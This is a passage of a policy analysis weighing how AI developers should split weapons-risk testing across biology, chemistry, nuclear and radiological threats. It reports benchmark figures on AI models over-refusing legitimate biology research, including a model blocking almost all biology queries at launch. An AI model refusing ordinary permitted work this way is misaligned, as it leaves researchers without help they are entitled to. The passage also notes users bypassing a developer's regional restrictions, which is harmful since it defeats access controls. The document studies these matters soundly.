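Testing for biological weapons risk is easily the most worthwhile. The chemistry exam is more worthwhile than either nuclear test, even though the harm at stake is smaller, because it costs so little to run. The unclassified nuclear test is the least worthwhile because it can't include the most important questions, so even a high score would probably not change what the developer does.

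The classified nuclear test would equal the biology test if the added nuclear harm were 200:

200 × 0.3 × 0.5 ÷ 10 = 3

The nuclear test costs twice as much as the biology test, so someone who accepts the other numbers should want the nuclear test first if they think AI adds more than twice as much nuclear harm as biological harm.

The table covers only the first test of each kind, and later ones usually provide less information. Suppose each further biology test is half as likely as the one before to change anything. The values of the first six biology tests are then 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.375, 0.19 and 0.09. A developer that always chose the most valuable remaining test would run three on biology, one on chemistry, two more on biology, the classified nuclear test, and then a sixth on biology. Six of these eight tests would be biological, compared with all eight on OpenAI's list for GPT-Rosalind-6.

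Different invented numbers would give a different split, so this example doesn't show that six is right. But diminishing returns are a good reason to give every weapon at least one test, unless that test would cost too much or could not affect a decision.

Some biology tests may already be much less useful than they were. OpenAI and Anthropic treat their most capable models as if they had reached the lower biological threshold, and another test on known threats is unlikely to change how they treat a stronger model. The useful biology tests are now mostly those that cover novel weapons or assess weaker models that still have lighter safeguards.

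The formula has a flaw that matters for nuclear weapons, which is that it multiplies averages. An added harm of 10 could mean a 95% chance that AI adds nothing and a 5% chance that it adds 200. If the classified test could tell these apart perfectly, it would change safeguards only 5% of the time, but always when there was a lot of harm to avoid. Its value would be:

0.05 × 200 × 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.5

That is more than three times the figure in the table, but still well below the figure for the first biology test. When a danger is probably small but could be very large, a test that can show how large it is has more value than one would estimate from the average harm alone.

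### The case that biology gets too much

The figure of 100 for biology is also the one critics would dispute. The best laboratory trial found that AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant benefit, and Peppin and colleagues had already warned that making a weapon takes much more than a plan. If the added harm were 1 instead of 100, the first biology test would be worth 0.03, less than anything else in the table.

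The formula also leaves out the burden that safeguards place on the people they block. Researchers have begun to measure this burden, and for some models it is high. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design. Within each matched set of three, the requests differed mainly in the protein involved: a harmless human one, one from a dangerous pathogen, or one under the tightest controls.

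Overall, the models refused 20.0% of the requests about harmless proteins, but individual rates ranged from zero to 91.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, up from 33.3% for its predecessor. Both versions refused every request about the most tightly controlled proteins, so the increased strictness brought no improvement in that group. Grok 4.20 refused only 3.0% of the harmless requests and 81.7% of those about the most tightly controlled proteins, which suggests that a developer can avoid much of the unnecessary refusal.

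In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and software on 61 routine tasks, which specialists had adapted from published research, and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones.

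Most of these refusals came from filters that acted before the model could process the task. With GPT-5.5, for example, a filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. Combinations that refused many routine tasks also refused many hazardous ones, so the filters probably responded more to alarming vocabulary than to the biology. The routine tasks contained a lot of this vocabulary, so most biologists would presumably get fewer refusals in an ordinary week. Both teams work for private companies, which may have a commercial interest in looser filters.

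SecureBio, whose staff want stronger safeguards against the worst misuse, found far fewer refusals when it put 144 harmless biology questions to 52 models (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026, *BioTIER*). Most models answered more than 98% of the questions. The main exceptions were Claude models, with Sonnet 4.6 answering 76.3% and Opus 4.7 answering 78.7%. The questions they wrongly refused were mostly on topics close to dangerous ones.

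The studies differ partly because SecureBio's harmless questions were mostly short and conceptual, whereas the other two teams asked for work that a professional biologist might delegate. A student will seldom have trouble getting help to understand a virus, but a scientist who wants help designing a drug may have a lot.

Marshall and colleagues also tested models on 398 prompts that they thought a model should refuse to answer for the general public. The strictest model refused 96.4% of them and the most permissive refused 5.6%. This strengthens the critics' case, because a careful company's filters will inconvenience its own customers, while an attacker may be able to use another model. However, the permissive models were mostly older, smaller or open-weight. The researchers checked whether a model gave the substance of an answer but not whether the answer was correct, so an attacker who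 switched models might get much worse help.

Refusal rates also go out of date quickly. When SecureBio repeated its tests on four models within weeks, the refusal rates of three had changed by at least 12 percentage points on the dangerous prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose by 28 points, and it still answered nearly all the harmless questions.

Anthropic gave up a particularly large amount of legitimate use when it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. An update in August cut the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing. This mainly helped people with health or educational questions. Anthropic conceded that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable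 5 for their work, because it still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

OpenAI also acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. It offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company and meet its safety criteria. Anthropic set up a biology access programme in September, in partnership with the US government.

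Programmes like these should help large universities and drug companies, but they may do less for small laboratories. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist's account on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an attempt to design a Lassa fever vaccine with help from ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, after the Nigerian government asked researchers for one. The author supports safeguards but asks what happens when they also restrict work that would prevent disease. One account can't establish how common the problem is. But if a safeguard delays a vaccine, the resulting deaths count against the safeguard, and no developer has published an estimate of them.

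This is a stronger argument against crude filters than against biology tests. A filter that can't tell antivenom research from poison-making needs more testing, and the benchmarks that exposed the problem are biology tests. Developers' usual exams measure what a model knows, which doesn't help them decide what a filter should block. Developers would probably do more good by shifting some of their effort from those exams to measuring refusals.

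### Biology cases in Anthropic's misuse report

Critics can fairly ask for evidence that anyone dangerous wants a chatbot's help with biology, and Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, offers some. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Two were about changes that might make a virus more dangerous, one was about how poxviruses evade the immune system, and two were about venoms and toxins. Anthropic banned the accounts and says the users had bypassed its regional restrictions.

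None of the scientists said they planned to hurt anyone, and research on viruses or venom can lead to vaccines or painkillers. One project stood out because civilian researchers planned to carry it out at a military institute, but Anthropic still did not know its purpose. The company says of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It adds that some might not know the purpose of their own work, as in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

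Anthropic's filters blocked the request connected with the military institute. A bird flu researcher could use only older, weaker models, which gave mostly clerical help. The toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic designed its filters to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds. Anthropic concludes that filters cannot reliably detect an expert's intentions, and that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

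Two former officials who reviewed the report before publication drew firmer conclusions from it. Andrew Weber, who once ran the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, told the New York Times that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the CDC, said they supported concerns that hostile users were covertly seeking AI's help to build pathogens. Weber's description goes further than the evidence. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

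Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases show that scientists with laboratories, funding and state backing want to use the most capable models, even when a company tries to keep them out. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude has made worse.

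The report is not enough to determine how attention should be divided among the four weapons, because it presents only selected cases and has no chapter on nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic's nuclear classifier may have flagged nothing worth reporting, or the company may have told only the government what it flagged.

### The case that the other weapons get too little

The strongest criticism from the other side is that developers planned for a terrorist who has no uranium, then applied the conclusion to governments that have it. In biology, too, Weber worries mainly about states, and he wants to keep Russian, Chinese and North Korean researchers away from models with this level of biological ability. It would be odd to fear a government's use of AI for biological weapons and ignore its possible use for nuclear ones.

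How much AI could add depends on what limits nuclear programmes, and specialists disagree about that. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp studied how about 20 countries developed the technology for enriching uranium. He concluded that even developing countries may now be able to make nuclear weapons without outside help, and he urged policymakers to work on governments' motives instead of relying on technology controls. If he is right, AI would add little, because most governments without nuclear weapons lack them by choice.

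Jacques Hymans gives more weight to competence. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), he reported that all seven countries that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded, and those three took about 17 years. Hymans blames leaders who interfered with their scientists' work and damaged their professional standards. AI might help such a programme by doing some of the work its scientists do badly, but a leader who ignores good scientists might also ignore what the AI produces.

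Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who interviewed American weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), argued that design depends on judgement that people pass on by working together. They thought the skill might die out if countries stopped designing weapons for long enough. If they were right, a model that learned only from text should have trouble replacing an experienced designer. But virology experts once made similar claims about their own field, and models later beat most of them on a written test of practical problems.

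This research shows that a lack of materials doesn't fully explain why state nuclear programmes fail. Anthropic's published reason for setting nuclear weapons aside doesn't address Hymans's evidence. However, none of the research was about chatbots, and it doesn't show that AI adds much to nuclear danger.

For radiological weapons, the dispute is over which harms to count. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the security of radioactive material in *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2019). Experts it consulted thought a dirty bomb would do most of its harm through economic damage and deaths during evacuations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its security rules on deaths and injuries from radiation itself. The auditors recommended that the NRC also count economic damage and evacuation deaths, but the NRC disagreed.

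An AI developer has to make the same choice. If economic damage raised the added radiological harm in the table from 1 to 10, the value of a radiological test would rise to 0.75, the same as the third biology test. But the specialists mostly propose measures that have nothing to do with AI. They want radioactive sources to be better secured and, where possible, replaced with safer technology that doesn't need them. If a lack of material is what stops an attacker, guarding these sources may well prevent more harm per dollar than testing a model.

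Developers have a good reply, though they have not used it to explain their decisions. Governments already spend heavily on keeping nuclear material safe. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, employs more than 2,000 people, while the Biological Weapons Convention has a support staff of only a handful. A company that wants to add something useful should favour the neglected problem, which is biology if government and company spending are counted together.

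That reply justifies a small nuclear effort by companies, but not the lack of one. Inspectors count material and visit sites, but they don't test what a weapons engineer could learn from a new AI model, and only the model's developer can give anyone access to test this before release.

### What could change the ranking

Progress in engineering is the most obvious development to watch, and conventional weapons may give an early sign of it. Anthropic's September report describes six cases in which people used Claude to work on conventional weapons, such as guided rockets and drone swarms, or to gather intelligence and buy parts for weapons programmes. The people building weapons already had expertise and hardware, and used Claude mainly for software. One group tested a rocket in the field. Anthropic has also begun to measure this kind of ability and reports consistent progress on simulated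 weapons tasks.

Although writing guidance software is very different from designing a nuclear weapon, a government nuclear programme would use AI in much the same way, by giving it engineering problems whose solutions the programme's own staff could check and build on. If models became able to do such work without expert help, the figure of 10 for added nuclear harm would be too low.

The ranking would change only if nuclear harm grew faster than biological harm. Better models would probably help people make both kinds of weapon. If both figures in the table rose tenfold, the first biology test would be worth 30 and the classified nuclear test 1.5, so the biology test would still be worth 20 times as much. Evidence that AI helps well-resourced teams much more with physics and engineering than with laboratory biology would matter more than any general rise in test scores.

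If several more governments decided to build nuclear weapons, that could matter as much as a change in the AI models, because it would multiply the number of users the models could help.

Cheaper or more accessible fissile material would weaken the main argument for ranking nuclear weapons below biological ones. If the added nuclear harm from small groups rises in proportion to their chance of getting material, that chance would have to grow 20-fold to raise the harm from 10 to 200. In the earlier example, it would have to rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. No increase that large appears to have happened, but a company is unlikely to notice one early, so governments would have to give the warning. Wider screening of DNA orders could also raise the ranking of nuclear weapons relative to biological ones, by making biological materials harder to get.

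Government testing could change the calculation soonest, because it affects both the cost and the quality of tests. In November 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced a taskforce to test AI models for national security risks, including in nuclear and radiological security. The taskforce brought together the Energy Department, ten of its national laboratories and several other agencies.

Suppose such a group wrote one classified exam and ran it on the models of ten developers. If the total cost stayed at 10, each developer's share would be 1:

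10 × 0.3 × 0.5 ÷ 1 = 1.5

A shared classified test would then be worth as much as the second biology test, even if nobody changed their mind about how dangerous nuclear weapons are. Running the shared test ten times would add to the cost, but its value would stay well above 0.15 unless each run was very expensive.

The test could be useful even if the government didn't publish the scores. The government could tell each developer only whether its model needed stronger nuclear safeguards, which would reveal far less than marks for individual answers. Developers would still have to agree in advance to act on that advice because, by the rule above, a test is useful only if it can change a decision.
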